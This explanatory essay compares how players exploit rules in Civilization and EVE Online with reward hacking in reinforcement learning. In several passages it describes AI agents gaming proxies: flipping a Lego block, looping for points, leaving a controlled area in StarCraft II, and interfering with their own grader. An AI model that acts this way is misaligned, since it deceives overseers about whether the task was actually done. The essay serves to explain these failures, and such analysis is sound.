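# How players exploit games, and what game designers' remedies offer to reinforcement learning

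## Why players and learning agents find what designers missed

An exploit in a video game is a way to gain an advantage that the designer did not intend. It can depend on a mistake in the program or on rules that work exactly as written. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error on a numerical score. The system finds a way to raise the score without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. In both fields, one party writes the rules and rewards certain outcomes, and another party, which had no part in writing the rules, looks for the easiest way to get the rewards.

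### Games as sets of incentives

A game designer decides what players can do, what they gain and give up with each action, and how they learn the result, but the players choose their own moves. In *Game design is simple, actually* (2025), the online-game designer Raph Koster describes a game as a problem built out of constraints, which players know as the rules, with a goal that distinguishes it from a toy.

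Snake, an early computer game, balances reward against risk with only a few rules. The player steers a snake towards apples. Each apple is a gain, but it also makes the snake longer and more likely to run into itself. If the snake didn't grow, a player could keep collecting apples with hardly any effort.

Players learn such a system by repeatedly looking at the situation, guessing what will work, trying it, seeing what happens and revising the guess. They need feedback to do this, so a game has to show which actions are available, confirm that the player has used one, show what changed, and indicate whether the change brought the goal nearer. Koster imagines a broken Tetris in which completing a line sometimes raises the score and sometimes lowers it. Nobody could work out from such a score what the game was about. A score rewards players and also shows them what to aim for, so if it rewards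 the wrong thing, they learn to aim for the wrong thing.

### Koster on players as optimisers

In a 2003 keynote, Koster argued that players who want to advance in a game will always optimise. If they see a quicker way to the goal than the one the designer intended, they take it. They also try to make the game as predictable as they can. He likened this habit to the taste for steady jobs and sensible shoes, and told his fellow game makers that they were fighting a "losing battle" against the human brain. Predictability spoils a game for its players because, in his theory, the fun lies in learning the game's patterns. Tic-tac-toe, for example, holds a child's interest until the child works out how never to lose.

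*Theory of Fun for Game Design* (Koster, 2013) gives a parallel from school. Pupils who could see at a glance that x = 5 solves x² + 5 = 30 resented having to write out the steps. But pupils who skip the steps are more likely to forget that x = −5 is also a solution, so they get a correct answer but miss part of what the exercise was meant to teach.

He also illustrated the argument with a choice. Suppose a game gives one experience point, the unit in which many games measure a character's progress, for pressing a button, and one for fighting a monster that might kill the character. He expected most players to press the button. Some would complain that the designer should never have included it, but would keep pressing it because they felt they had to keep up with everyone else. Removing the button only partly helps, because any risk-free way of killing the monster has the same effect. So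 does a method with an uncertain return, if that return is the best the game offers for the risk.

Another designer objected that traditional game design produces the dull route, and that designers who call it inevitable have given up on their job. Koster replied that the habit comes from people and that games only bring it out. He made an exception for games with a very large space of possibilities, especially contests between players, where a human opponent keeps changing the puzzle. Both sides argued from experience, and neither had data on how many players behave this way. The claim also covers only players who seek advancement, and many people play for company or for the story. Designers still have to plan for the optimisers, because one player who finds a safe and profitable route can publish it for all the others.

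### Exploits, glitches and reward loops

A player who shoots monsters from a ledge they cannot reach has found an exploit. The word refers to the advantage the player gains, whatever its cause. A glitch is program behaviour that the game's makers did not intend. Players of the online game *World of Warcraft* could once walk up mountainsides that were supposed to be impassable and reach unfinished parts of the world.

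A rule exploit achieves a result nobody intended by using mechanics that work as designed. In *EverQuest*, another online game, characters could lose levels by dying. Some players died on purpose so that they could fight lower-level opponents while keeping their higher-level equipment. A game designer interviewed by the Critical Path Project, an archive of conversations with designers, distinguished between a computer game's formal rules, which players cannot break unless there is a bug, and its informal rules, which amount to a contract between designer and player. He said players may break the informal rules, and he found it exciting when they did.

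An exploit can give a game a dominant strategy, which beats all others in every situation and so removes choice, or a reward loop, a sequence of actions that returns to where it began and gives a reward each time. "Water Finds a Crack" (2011), Soren Johnson's column in *Game Developer*, has an example of each. In *Ultima Online*, the "tank-mage", a character with both heavy armour and powerful spells, displaced most other kinds of character. In *Morrowind*, players jumped on the spot for hours because every jump raised their acrobatics skill.

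### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, the AI system, called the agent, repeats a cycle much like the player's. It takes an action, observes what has changed and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for actions that bring the mug closer to its place, such as the sink, and negative reward for breaking it. Nobody shows the robot the right movements, so it has to find them by trying.

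Training aims to maximize total reward over time, so an agent can learn an action that gives no immediate reward if it leads to reward later. This also makes reward loops attractive. Suppose finishing a level gives 100 points and ends the attempt, while a ten-step loop gives 3 points each time. Over 1,000 steps, the loop gives 300 points. A loop that takes k steps and gives r points yields about rT/k points in an attempt of T steps, which exceeds any fixed reward for finishing if T is large enough. Tripling the reward for finishing only triples the number of steps the loop needs to overtake it.

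Trainers have to supply an environment, a reward function and a grader. The environment is the program the agent acts in, including its starting states, permitted actions and their consequences. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens in the environment into the number the agent is trained to raise. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent has done the task, and its verdict often determines the reward. In older usage, the reward function is part of the environment, but separate terms make it easier to say where a fault lies.

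Language models learn through the same cycle, but the parts look different from those of a game. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a typical coding task. The environment provides a copy of a software project, an operating system and tools for working on the code. The model receives written instructions to fix a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests to check that they pass. Other environments imitate a booking website or a spreadsheet program, and a single spreadsheet environment may support hundreds of tasks.

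Some training algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task and favouring whatever the better-scoring ones did. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One success can be enough to start the learning. But the algorithm uses only the score, so an exploit that the grader accepts counts as a success, and further training will make it more common. One interviewee said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked."

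That requirement is hard to meet because trainers can seldom reward exactly what they want. The real goal may occur so rarely that an agent would never reach it by chance, or it may be hard to describe exactly, as a suitably polite tone is. So trainers reward a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal, such as passing tests in place of working software. An agent can raise a proxy without getting any closer to the goal, and training favours ways of doing this whenever they are easier to find than ways of achieving the goal.

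### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its everyday example is a student who gets marks for correct homework and copies a classmate's answers. Krakovna had used the name since April 2018 for a public list of cases, which grew from 30 entries to about 60 in two years.

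The cases fall into two groups, depending on where the designer went wrong. In one, the environment is sound but the reward is flawed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, since that face is well off the floor when the block is stacked. The agent instead turned the red block upside down, which also raised the bottom face and took far less skill. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily leave out such conditions because a person asked to stack blocks wouldn't need to be told them.

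In the other group, the reward is reasonable but the environment has holes. For example, a simulated figure being trained to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. The usual remedy for a flawed reward is to change what the agent is rewarded for, while the remedy for a hole in the environment is to repair the bug or add a restriction that everyone had taken for granted. Dharna and colleagues trace many such holes to an assumption that agents will approach a task roughly as people do. Agents are bound only by the limits someone has programmed, so they don't observe the unstated ones that people respect out of common sense or a feel for how objects behave.

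This division is similar to the one between rule exploits and glitches, but not the same. An environment can have a hole even when all its code works, because the designer may have left out a rule.

The border between weaknesses of the environment and hacked rewards is fuzzy, as a case from the strategy game *StarCraft II* shows. Researchers trained agents to command small groups of soldiers in battle. The rewards went up, but when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over the troops and fought rather well. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI would no longer step in, so Dharna and colleagues class the case as a weakness of the environment. They add that it would have been a case of a hacked reward if the researchers had instead penalised the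 agents for handing over control. The agents' behaviour would have been the same in both cases, so the label depends on which repair the researchers chose.

Rewards and environments also depend on each other. A boat in the racing game *CoastRunners* could circle for points instead of finishing only because the targets it hit kept reappearing. Krakovna and colleagues treat the reward function and the environment as parts of one task specification, so a mistake in either can leave the task misspecified. They attribute exploited simulator bugs to false assumptions about how the environment works, often about details the designer never considered. They also point out that a reward function is stored somewhere, on a computer or in a person's head, so an agent might use a flaw in the environment to reach it and alter it.

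There is also no sharp line between an exploit and a welcome discovery. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that no expert expected and that helped it win the game. The upside-down Lego block was equally unexpected. Krakovna and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and say they have no objective way to divide it. Whether a result counts as an exploit depends largely on the researcher's purpose. A researcher who only wants to know how well an algorithm raises a score may regard the flipped block as a good result. For anyone who wants blocks stacked, better algorithms make careful specification more important, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

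### Why compare the two fields

Game designers have decades of experience with players who search their rules for easy rewards, and they have tried many remedies in public, so their record is worth testing as a source of methods for trainers. The comparison may fail because the two groups want different things. Designers want players to enjoy themselves, so they can keep an exploit that players like, as the makers of the *Tribes* shooting games did with "skiing", a way of moving faster than they had planned. Trainers want the agent to acquire an ability, and an agent that collects its reward through a loophole has not acquired it. Boredom, which Koster saw as a consequence of optimising, also limits how long a person will repeat a loop, but it does not limit a training algorithm. Most important, a player usually knows what the designer intended. Someone playing *CoastRunners* understands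 that the point is to win the race, even though hitting targets earns points, whereas the agent in that experiment had only the score. Language models narrow this gap because they can often work out what the writer of a task meant, but a loophole can still do harm. When NIST, the US standards institute, judges whether a test result is valid, it does not consider what the model understood, because a solution that goes against the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement whether or not the model knew better.

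## Civilization: dominant strategies and reward loops in the rules

*Civilization* is a series of strategy games in which players found cities on a map of tiles and build an empire turn by turn. Soren Johnson worked on the third game and led the design of the fourth at the studio Firaxis. Most of the exploits in his *Game Developer* column are rule exploits. His team used the phrase "water finds a crack" to describe how players would find any hole in the rules and use it over and over. Johnson thought the greatest danger was that players could not forget an exploit once they had learned it.

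He had learned about one of the oldest exploits from players. In CivFanatics' *One Civ, Many Worlds*, he recalls discovering on the forums of the fan site Apolyton how little he knew about the game. People there wrote "ICS", short for "Infinite City Sleaze", and assumed everyone understood it.

### Planting and felling forests

In *Civilization III*, a worker who cuts down a forest gives the nearest city 10 units of production, which the city spends on buildings and soldiers. Later in the game, workers can also plant forests. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they create a reward loop in which a worker repeatedly plants and cuts down a forest on the same tile, earning 10 units each time. A player with a worker on every tile has an endless supply of production. Players called this lumberjacking, and Johnson describes it as mind-numbing for anyone who wanted to play as well as possible.

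Firaxis limited how often players could receive the bonus for clearing forest. A smaller bonus would only have slowed the loop down. Under the notes that Jeffrey Morris of Firaxis posted for version 1.16f, players could receive the bonus only once per game. On Apolyton, Davor asked in *How does IFE work in the patch 1.17f?* what had changed, since he had about six workers planting and felling on one square and still saw messages about 10 units. He was told that each forest square now gave the bonus only once. On that reading, repeating the cycle on a square earns nothing, and a player with F forest squares can collect at most 10F units, however long the game lasts. In *patch v1 21f readme is here*, Morris (2002) lists another forest fix, for an exploit that involved planting forests on enemy territory.

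The jumping in *Morrowind* was a similar loop, and players also ran into a wall for hours to raise their Athletics skill. In his column, Johnson explains that in both cases players trade time for safety, and undervalue their time until the game becomes a grind.

### Fifty small cities or five large ones

Infinite City Sleaze is a dominant strategy that comes from a small bonus. Each citizen of a city works one tile of the surrounding land, and the city also works the tile it stands on without using a citizen. C citizens in n cities therefore work C + n tiles. A player with 100 citizens works 150 tiles with 50 cities of size 2, but only 105 with 5 cities of size 20. The game gave several other bonuses per city, all of which favoured having many small cities.

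According to Johnson's Designer Notes for his later game *Old World* (2021), one player of the first *Civilization* worked out that the best plan was to put a city on every fourth tile of the map. The strategy made the highest difficulty levels trivial, but it could leave the player with a hundred cities to manage. Players who used it knew they were breaking the game, yet many could not stop.

Firaxis had trouble designing an upkeep charge that would discourage players from founding many undeveloped cities. A forum thread, *2K Greg's recent posts on the 2K forums*, quotes Johnson's explanation from the *Civilization IV* manual. Earlier games charged upkeep for buildings, so players with a few well-developed cities paid more than players with many empty ones. *Civilization IV* instead charged upkeep for each city, at a rate that rose with the size of the empire.

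### Why a rising cost changes the best strategy

If every city brings in 8 gold a turn and has a fixed upkeep of 5, each one makes a profit of 3, and the player should keep building forever. If upkeep per city is instead 0.5 gold times the number of cities, seven cities cost 3.5 each, or 24.5 in all, and eight cost 4 each, or 32. The eighth city therefore adds 7.5 to the total upkeep, slightly less than the 8 it brings in. The ninth adds 8.5 and loses money, because it costs 4.5 itself and raises the upkeep of the other eight by 0.5 each.

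A ban on more than eight cities would also stop the player at eight, but the ninth city would still be worth having, so everyone would build up to the limit in every game and resent it. With a rising cost, players stop because another city would make them poorer, and where they stop depends on their situation. If richer land made each city worth 12 gold, the best number would be twelve. Johnson wanted rules to create decisions like this, which are right in some circumstances and wrong in others.

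The actual charge was more complicated, and players soon measured it. In CivFanatics' *The Curious Cat*, a player added cities one at a time on a standard map, at one difficulty level, in the original release. The cost of each additional city rose sharply after about the tenth, reached 14 gold a turn for the 28th, and then dropped to 6 or 7. Each city's upkeep included a charge that rose with the number of cities, but the game capped that charge at 6 gold. Once every city had reached the cap, a new one no longer raised the upkeep of the others. A player with thirty cities therefore had less reason to stop expanding than a player with twenty.

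The same player found a way to avoid a second charge, which grew with a city's distance from the capital. The game rounded this charge, so it was zero for cities close to the capital. Nine cities in a ring, a layout he named the "Cheesy Circle", would cost nothing in distance upkeep and less than 2 gold each in the upkeep based on the number of cities. He had not yet tried the layout in a real game, but it shows that players treat a penalty as another rule to optimise.

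The charge also hurt players who weren't trying to exploit the game. *How to do better at Civ4 than you probably are*, a strategy guide, gives a rule of thumb that a new city costs about 5 gold a turn. It warns of a "liquidity trap" in which players who expand too fast can run out of money, fall behind in research and fail to reach the technologies that would raise their income. Johnson gave players a way to recover from this kind of decline in *Old World*. He explains in the Designer Notes on its economy that almost everything costs resources but workers are free, so a player with a failing economy can still produce them and rebuild.

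### Johnson's second answer

In 2011 Johnson wrote that upkeep had ended Infinite City Sleaze "at long last", but ten years later he no longer thought so. In the Designer Notes on city sites, he reviewed the remedies: *Civilization III* made distant or numerous cities less valuable through corruption and waste, *Civilization IV* charged upkeep, and *Civilization V* made the whole empire unhappier with each new city. He concluded that they only slowed players down in unpleasant ways and that more cities were still always better. He also found it perverse to make a game about building an empire and then punish players for building one.

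His two verdicts can be reconciled. A rising penalty limits expansion only while it exceeds the value of another city, and that value changes during a game and with every revision of the rules, so designers have to keep adjusting the penalty. One patch for *Civilization V*, listed in Valve's *Product Update*, raised the unhappiness from each city from 2 to 3 and halved another penalty on extra cities.

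Johnson's new answer was to allow cities only at predetermined sites. *Master of Orion*, an early space strategy game, never had the problem because its map had a limited number of planets. *Endless Legend* divided its land into territories and allowed one city in each. Johnson had tried something similar in a prototype of *Civilization III*, but dropped it because he wanted players' choices to determine the borders. *Old World* places the city sites at the start, and players decide how each city's territory spreads.

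Restricting cities to fixed sites looks like the ban that a rising cost was supposed to improve on, but it limits how tightly players can pack their cities. Johnson objected to that packing and had no objection to large empires. In *Old World*, a player who wants another city has to take another site, often from a tribe that occupies it, so wanting more cities leads to the expansion and conquest that the game is about. The change removed a puzzle that many players loved. Fans of *Civilization* used to post maps covered in dots to compare arrangements of cities. Johnson expected the change to be controversial but thought it made the game better.

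Other designers still find it useful to slow expansion. Colossal Order, the studio behind the city-building game *Cities: Skylines II*, added an upkeep cost that depends on how many map tiles a player has bought. Players and testers had found the game too easy, especially in its later stages, and the studio considered the cost a good way to pace their growth. Johnson's complaint doesn't apply in the same way here, because the studio wanted expansion to be harder for its own sake.

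### Surplus production and research

Another exploit in the early *Civilization* games came from rounding. Suppose a technology requires 100 research points. An empire that produces 20 points a turn discovers it in five turns. An empire that produces 21 also needs five turns, and under the old rules the 5 extra points were lost. Players noticed that after four turns they had 84 points and needed only 16 more, so they could change the tax rate for the last turn and take the rest as gold.

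Food and production worked the same way, so the best players visited every city on every turn to rearrange its citizens. Johnson concedes in his column that this was "a somewhat interesting sub-game", but it slowed the game down, and in multiplayer games anyone who didn't do it fell behind. *Civilization IV* carried the surplus forward to the next technology, citizen or building, which removed most of the reason to rearrange citizens every turn.

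But the new rule created another exploit, because some bonuses apply only to particular buildings. An aggressive leader, for instance, builds barracks at double speed. The game also limited how much production a city could carry forward and paid out the rest as gold. CivFanatics' *Hammer Overflow* works through an example at the slowest game speed. The player brings a building to within one turn of completion, then cuts down two forests and sacrifices one citizen, each worth 90 units of production, for a total of 270 before any bonus. The result depends on which building is under construction.

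| Building | Bonus | Surplus after bonus | Production carried forward | Gold paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monument | none | 270 | 90 | 180 |
| Barracks | doubled | 540 | 75 | 390 |
| Walls | tripled | 810 | 50 | 660 |

The player needed the walls only to triple the value of the wood before the game turned it into gold. The article's author had not used the trick in a game and thought it "borders on exploitative". Firaxis removed it with a patch in June 2009. According to the notes in Valve's *Product Update* (2009), bonuses for a specific building no longer count when the game calculates the gold.

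*Civilization VI* had a similar exploit, which one player explains in the forum thread *What do you guys think about the new chopping/production mechanic?* (2019). A city needs 25 more units of production to finish a wall, and a policy doubles production of walls. The player fells a forest worth 100 units, which the policy doubles to 200, leaving 175 after the wall is finished. The game let the player spend all 175 on a wonder, an expensive and unique building, although the policy was meant for walls. After the fix, only 75 could be spent on anything other than a wall.

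Rules can also undervalue surplus production. In *observations of a micromanager*, a player of *Civilization IV* noticed that surplus carried into a wonder did not receive the wonder's own bonus. With a bonus of 150%, each surplus unit counted as 1 instead of 2.5, a loss of 60%, so careful players still had a reason to avoid a surplus. Applying the next build's bonus to the surplus would fix this, but a player could then connect a supply of stone at the last moment and have its bonus apply to production from earlier turns.

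### The saved random seed

Battles in *Civilization* depend partly on chance, and players could save the game before an attack, reload if they lost, and try again until they won. Johnson's team tried to end this in *Civilization III*. A computer usually calculates random numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The designers stored the seed in the saved game, so a player who reloaded and made the same attack got the same result.

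Some players were grateful, but many missed the old reloading trick, and some accused the game of cheating because a lost battle came out the same every time they replayed it. In a discussion from December 2001, *the civ3 game is already calculated before you make your moves*, one player complained that a battle had ended the same way a dozen times in a row. In *Civilization II* he had reloaded and replayed battles to learn the odds, as practice for games against other people, and the saved seed made that impossible. Others explained that every unit draws the next number from one list, much as card players draw from one deck.

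Players could also use that explanation to get around the remedy. If a player reloads and first does something else that uses up a random number, the battle gets a different one. One participant recommended firing artillery before repeating the attack. In *Random Seed*, a *Civilization IV* player reports that his knight always lost to an archer if it attacked straight away, but always won if he gave orders to a ship first. He tried it about four more times with the same result. Another player, in *New Random Seed on Reload*, waited a turn before attacking again. The saved seed fixed the outcome only for a given order of moves, so players could still search for a better order, though this took more work than before.

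Firaxis then made the feature optional. In *New 'Civilization III' Update Patch Available NOW*, Rainier (2002) announced a patch on 19 April that included a rule called "Preserve Random Seed". The seed stayed fixed by default, so the game still discouraged reloading, but players could switch the rule off if they wanted to reload for a different outcome.

A reader of Johnson's column suggested reducing the incentive to reload instead. The reader's example was a role-playing game in which characters gain a random number of health points, from 1 to 10 for some classes, each time they advance a level. A bad roll permanently weakens the character, so players feel driven to reload. If the game narrowed the range or gave a fixed amount, players would gain little or nothing by reloading.

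### When to leave an exploit alone

Johnson concluded from the episode that designers can go too far in removing exploits. In his column, he proposes judging each exploit by its effect on play. The first test is whether it displaces every other way of playing or adds an enjoyable alternative. The second is whether it leads to an endless grind or gives players who need help a quick shortcut. Planting and felling forests fails the second test, and Infinite City Sleaze fails both. An exploit also should not spoil the game for opponents, which is why wasted production mattered more in multiplayer games.

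Johnson would let players switch an exploit on or off where possible, and he wrote that a designer "can't go wrong" by giving them that control. Some readers of his column disagreed. One objected that every option asks people to make a decision they may not understand, and someone replied that the seed setting was in an advanced menu for that reason. Another noted that people who share a multiplayer game may want different rules. A harsher critic said the column taught designers to punish players for being good at games, when it should have taught them to respect players' time. Someone replied that skilled players can win in several ways, so weakening one overpowered strategy does not punish skill.

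Johnson's example of a good exploit is the endless supply of lives in *Super Mario Bros.* The player repeatedly bounces a turtle shell against a staircase of blocks, and after enough consecutive hits, each further hit earns an extra life. The developers put this reward loop in on purpose. The player has to master a small feat of timing first, but can then quickly collect all the lives needed. The lives only give the player more attempts at the levels, which still have to be completed.

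## EVE Online: goods from nothing and a price that players could set

*EVE Online* is an online game about starships, run by the Icelandic company CCP Games. Its players all share one world, where they mine raw materials, build ships and trade with each other in a currency called ISK. Goods from an exploit go on sale to everyone and push down the income of players who make the same goods honestly, whereas an exploit in *Civilization* mostly affects the person who uses it and perhaps a few opponents. CCP investigated two exploits and published its findings. One, discovered in December 2008, came from a mistake in the code. The other, in 2012, came from a reward based on market prices, which players could change.

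### The reactor that the program skipped

Groups of players, called corporations, can build starbases that process minerals from moons. Each silo stores one kind of material. A reactor uses up material from silos and turns it into something more valuable, which goes into another silo. Players link these structures together, and the starbase's control tower runs the chain once an hour.

In *War makes thieves and peace hangs them*, CCP Lilith (2009) published the findings of the staff who investigated the fault. Moving goods takes database time, so the program never puts anything into a reactor. It only records whether the reactor had what it needed. Each hourly run has two phases. In the first, the program notes whether each reactor produced anything in the previous hour. It then checks that the inputs are there, uses them up and marks the reactor as having produced in the current hour. In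 the second phase, the silos collect a batch from every reactor that produced in the previous hour. The delay represents the time the reaction takes.

The order matters because a reactor depends on the structures that feed it, so the program starts with structures that have no incoming links and follows the links from there. A silo can start a chain because it holds a stock, and a mining array can because it gets its material from a moon. A reactor always needs inputs, so the programmers assumed that one with no incoming links could not be running and had the program skip it to save computing time.

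The assumption failed when a player started a reactor normally and then removed its incoming links. The program skipped the reactor in the first phase, so it never replaced the previous hour's note of the reactor's output. In the second phase, the silo at the other end collected another batch.

| Hour | Incoming links | Batches of input used | Batches added to silo, correct program | Batches added to silo, faulty program |
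|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | in place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | removed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | removed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A correct program delivers two batches of output for two batches of input, but the faulty one kept delivering a batch every hour for as long as the starbase ran.

CCP fixed the bug by having the program evaluate every reactor, with or without links. To find the reactors being used to exploit it, staff searched the database for any that had no incoming links but still counted as having produced in the previous hour. A working reactor could not stay in that state for more than an hour, so staff did not have to infer from players' wealth or habits who was using the bug.

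### What the reactors made

The search found 232 reactors at 178 starbases, which belonged to seven corporations. One corporation ran 81 of them and another only 3. Most of the reactors, 203, were making high-end materials such as ferrogel without the dysprosium or promethium that these materials normally require. Those were the two rarest moon minerals in the game, and players fought over the moons that had them.

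A reactor makes a fixed amount per hour, and CCP knew when each one had started. Its economists multiplied each material's total output by its average price, subtracted the cost of running the starbases and estimated the exploit's net value at about 6.7 trillion ISK. They put the full range at 6 to 12 trillion, because some reactors had shut down before the search and prices had once been higher. Three corporations accounted for 88% of the 6.7 trillion, which was equal to about 0.7% of the more than 964 trillion ISK traded on *EVE*'s market in 2008.

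The effect on particular goods was much larger. During 2008 the price of ferrogel fell while the quantity sold rose, and the price jumped when players heard about the exploit. The prices of ships that need these materials then rose too. The Deimos, a popular cruiser, had cost around 85 million ISK and its price had been falling, but afterwards it settled at about 95 million. The price of a missile launcher that doesn't need the materials rose a little in December and soon fell back, so a general rise in prices is an unlikely explanation. The comparison does not show exactly how far the exploit had lowered the price of a Deimos, because speculators bought heavily as soon as the news came out, before the ships had become more expensive to build.

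CCP's staff flew to each starbase and destroyed it. The company permanently banned 134 accounts, belonging to everyone directly involved and to people who had moved the goods, laundered the money or profited directly. Two of the corporations, including the largest operation, had been selling the proceeds to other players for real money. Two others had reinvested nearly everything in more reactors, and the remaining three had passed the profits to their members' other characters.

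### Why CCP missed the bug for four years

The bug probably existed from November 2004, when CCP introduced starbases. According to *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (Svarthol, 2008), CCP learned of it on 7 December 2008 from a petition, the game's form for asking staff for help. The petition had been in the queue for five days.

Other players had reported the problem earlier. In December 2008 CCP could not confirm receiving any petitions about it between 2004 and 2006, but by February it had found two from late October 2005 and one from late October 2007. Support staff had treated each as a fault at one player's starbase. In one of the 2005 cases they asked the player to file a bug report, which the testers closed because they could not reproduce the problem. At the time, CCP had no procedure to ensure that bug reports included steps to reproduce the fault. In 2007 staff correctly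 filed the petition as an exploit and helped the player, but they never opened an investigation.

CCP had kept few logs of what starbases did and had barely documented how they should work, so faults were hard to diagnose. The usual remedy was to pack up the structures and hope that the fault went away. At best, this fixed one starbase without changing the code.

The bug also mattered little at first. Until 2007, running a starbase probably cost too much for large-scale use of the bug to be profitable. CCP made two changes elsewhere in the game that increased demand for the materials: a new way to develop advanced equipment in late 2006 and an expansion in December 2007. As prices rose, the bug became very profitable, and the few corporations that knew about it built more reactors and kept it secret.

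The same growth in demand hid the extra supply. Trade in ferrogel had been increasing since 2005, so a further increase in 2008 did not stand out. CCP's economists could see the exploit clearly in the figures only after they had separated out the trades of the ten biggest exploiters, which required knowing who the exploiters were. They would have learned more from price and quantity together than from quantity alone. Rising demand normally raises prices, so when a price falls while sales grow, new supply is coming from somewhere. But honest producers can also be the source, so staff can use a price alarm only to decide where to look. Comparing the ferrogel sold with the dysprosium mined would have been more direct, because honest producers need dysprosium to make ferrogel.

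In response, CCP's testers began contacting players whose bug reports lacked the steps to reproduce the fault, and the company began restructuring how staff received and handled exploit reports. Its statistics department, which had been studying general trends in whichever markets interested it, would now concentrate on detecting anomalies automatically and actively monitoring individual items.

### Points for destroyed ships

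The 2012 exploit began with *Inferno*, an expansion released on 22 May that overhauled faction warfare, in which players join the militias of four rival empires and fight over territory. CCP Games' pre-release post, *Factional Warfare overhaul*, said the change was needed because safe missions against computer-controlled enemies paid the most and did the least for the war, while fights between players paid very little.

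Under the new rule, players who destroyed an enemy's ship received loyalty points in proportion to what the enemy had lost. They could spend the points in their faction's store, on items that they could then sell to others for ISK. The formula was:

points = (market value of ship − maximum insurance payout + value of fitted equipment + value of cargo) ÷ 10,000

It gave about 24 points for a cheap frigate worth 450,000 ISK, insured for 312,000 and fitted with 100,000 of equipment, and 127,600 points for a freighter with a billion ISK of cargo.

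The designers anticipated that players might farm the reward. They subtracted the maximum insurance payout whether or not the ship was insured, so nobody could collect both in full. They also gave no points for defending territory, because players might have done so repeatedly in safe systems. Dividing by 10,000 gave further protection because, if a point is worth 1,000 ISK, the reward is a tenth of the loss. Two friends who take turns destroying each other's ships would then lose nine tenths of what they put in.

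That protection worked only while the game's valuations stayed reasonably close to real costs. Suppose the game values an item at V ISK, replacing it really costs c ISK, and one point is worth w ISK. Destroying the item brings in V/10,000 points, worth wV/10,000 ISK, so destroying it on purpose is profitable when V/c is greater than 10,000/w. The game would have to value the item at more than ten times its replacement cost if points were worth 1,000 ISK each, but only more than five times if they were worth 2,000 ISK.

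### The datacore loop

A group in Goonswarm, one of the game's large alliances, read the formula before the release and prepared for it. Aryth, who was involved, told the story a month later in *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (2012). The account is boastful, but it gives enough numbers to check the central trade.

The players enlisted their own characters in opposing militias, then had one character fly a cargo ship full of goods and another destroy it. They did this around Yulai, a neutral system where neither faction's police would attack the characters.

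The players began with datacores, research items that CCP had just added to the faction stores. The game valued one type at 317,000 ISK. Store prices depended on how much territory a faction controlled, and the players' faction controlled enough to halve them, so a datacore cost 25 points and 25,000 ISK. At 2,000 ISK per point, 25,000 ISK is worth 12.5 points, so the full price was 37.5 points.

Destroying a datacore should have earned 317,000/10,000, or 31.7 points, for a loss of 5.8. But when a ship explodes, on average about half of its cargo survives, and the game awarded points for the surviving cargo too. The players loaded what was left into another ship and blew that up, repeating this until nothing remained. If they started with 1,000 datacores, they received points for 1,000, then about 500, then 250, and so on, which adds up to 2,000. Each datacore therefore earned about 63.4 points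 in total.

The profit was about 26 points per datacore, before the cost of the ships. Each round of this reward loop increased the stake by about 69%, so five rounds would have multiplied it almost fourteenfold as long as prices held. To keep their own costs down, the players also donated points to systems that their faction held, which raised the faction's level of control and so lowered its store prices. Aryth writes that they did this repeatedly when the faction's level slipped, while other members of the militia attributed the sudden gains to their own skill.

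*Patch notes for Inferno* (CCP Navigator, 2012) listed a fix for 31 May, nine days after the release, that stopped the game from counting cargo that survived. Each datacore then brought in only 31.7 points, and the loop ran at a loss. The margin was thin, though, because the store would have halved its prices once more at the highest level of control.

| Rule on surviving cargo | Store prices | Cost of a datacore, in points | Points received | Gain or loss |
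|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | half | 37.5 | 63.4 | +25.9 |
| Not counted | half | 37.5 | 31.7 | −5.8 |
| Not counted | quarter | 18.75 | 31.7 | +12.95 |

The last row is calculated from the published price scale, with the game's valuation unchanged. Aryth does not claim that the players did this. The calculation shows that the patch could not have stopped the loop under all conditions. CCP had corrected the number of items that earned points but not the valuation.

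### Moving the average

CCP Games' ruling on the case, *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012), describes the valuation as a rolling average of recent market prices. CCP did not give the number of days it covered, so the players had to work it out. They chose a nearly worthless implant, of which players across the whole game bought only 5 to 10 in three months, and traded it among themselves for billions of ISK. After a couple of the game's Friday updates, the implant's official value had reached a record high. They concluded that the game averaged prices over about 90 days and across all of *EVE*.

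This worked because the items sold so rarely. Suppose players have bought ten of an item in the period, at 1 million ISK each, and a player then sells one to another of their own characters for 1 billion. The average rises to 1,010 million divided by 11, or about 92 million. The item still costs 1 million to replace, so the game now values it at about 92 times its replacement cost, far beyond the five or ten times that makes the loop profitable. If the market had recorded 10,000 sales in the period, the same transaction would have raised the average only to 1.1 million. The player loses only the market taxes on the sale, because the rest of the billion ISK goes to their own character.

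The players then picked an unwanted item from the faction store, bought it repeatedly at inflated prices in a remote part of the game and waited for its official value to rise. After that they could buy the item cheaply, destroy it for a large number of points and buy more. The designers had used the average price as a proxy for what an enemy had lost, which was reasonable while people traded for ordinary reasons, but the new rule gave players a reason to manipulate it. They were changing the number that the game used to calculate their reward, much as some AI agents interfere with their own grader.

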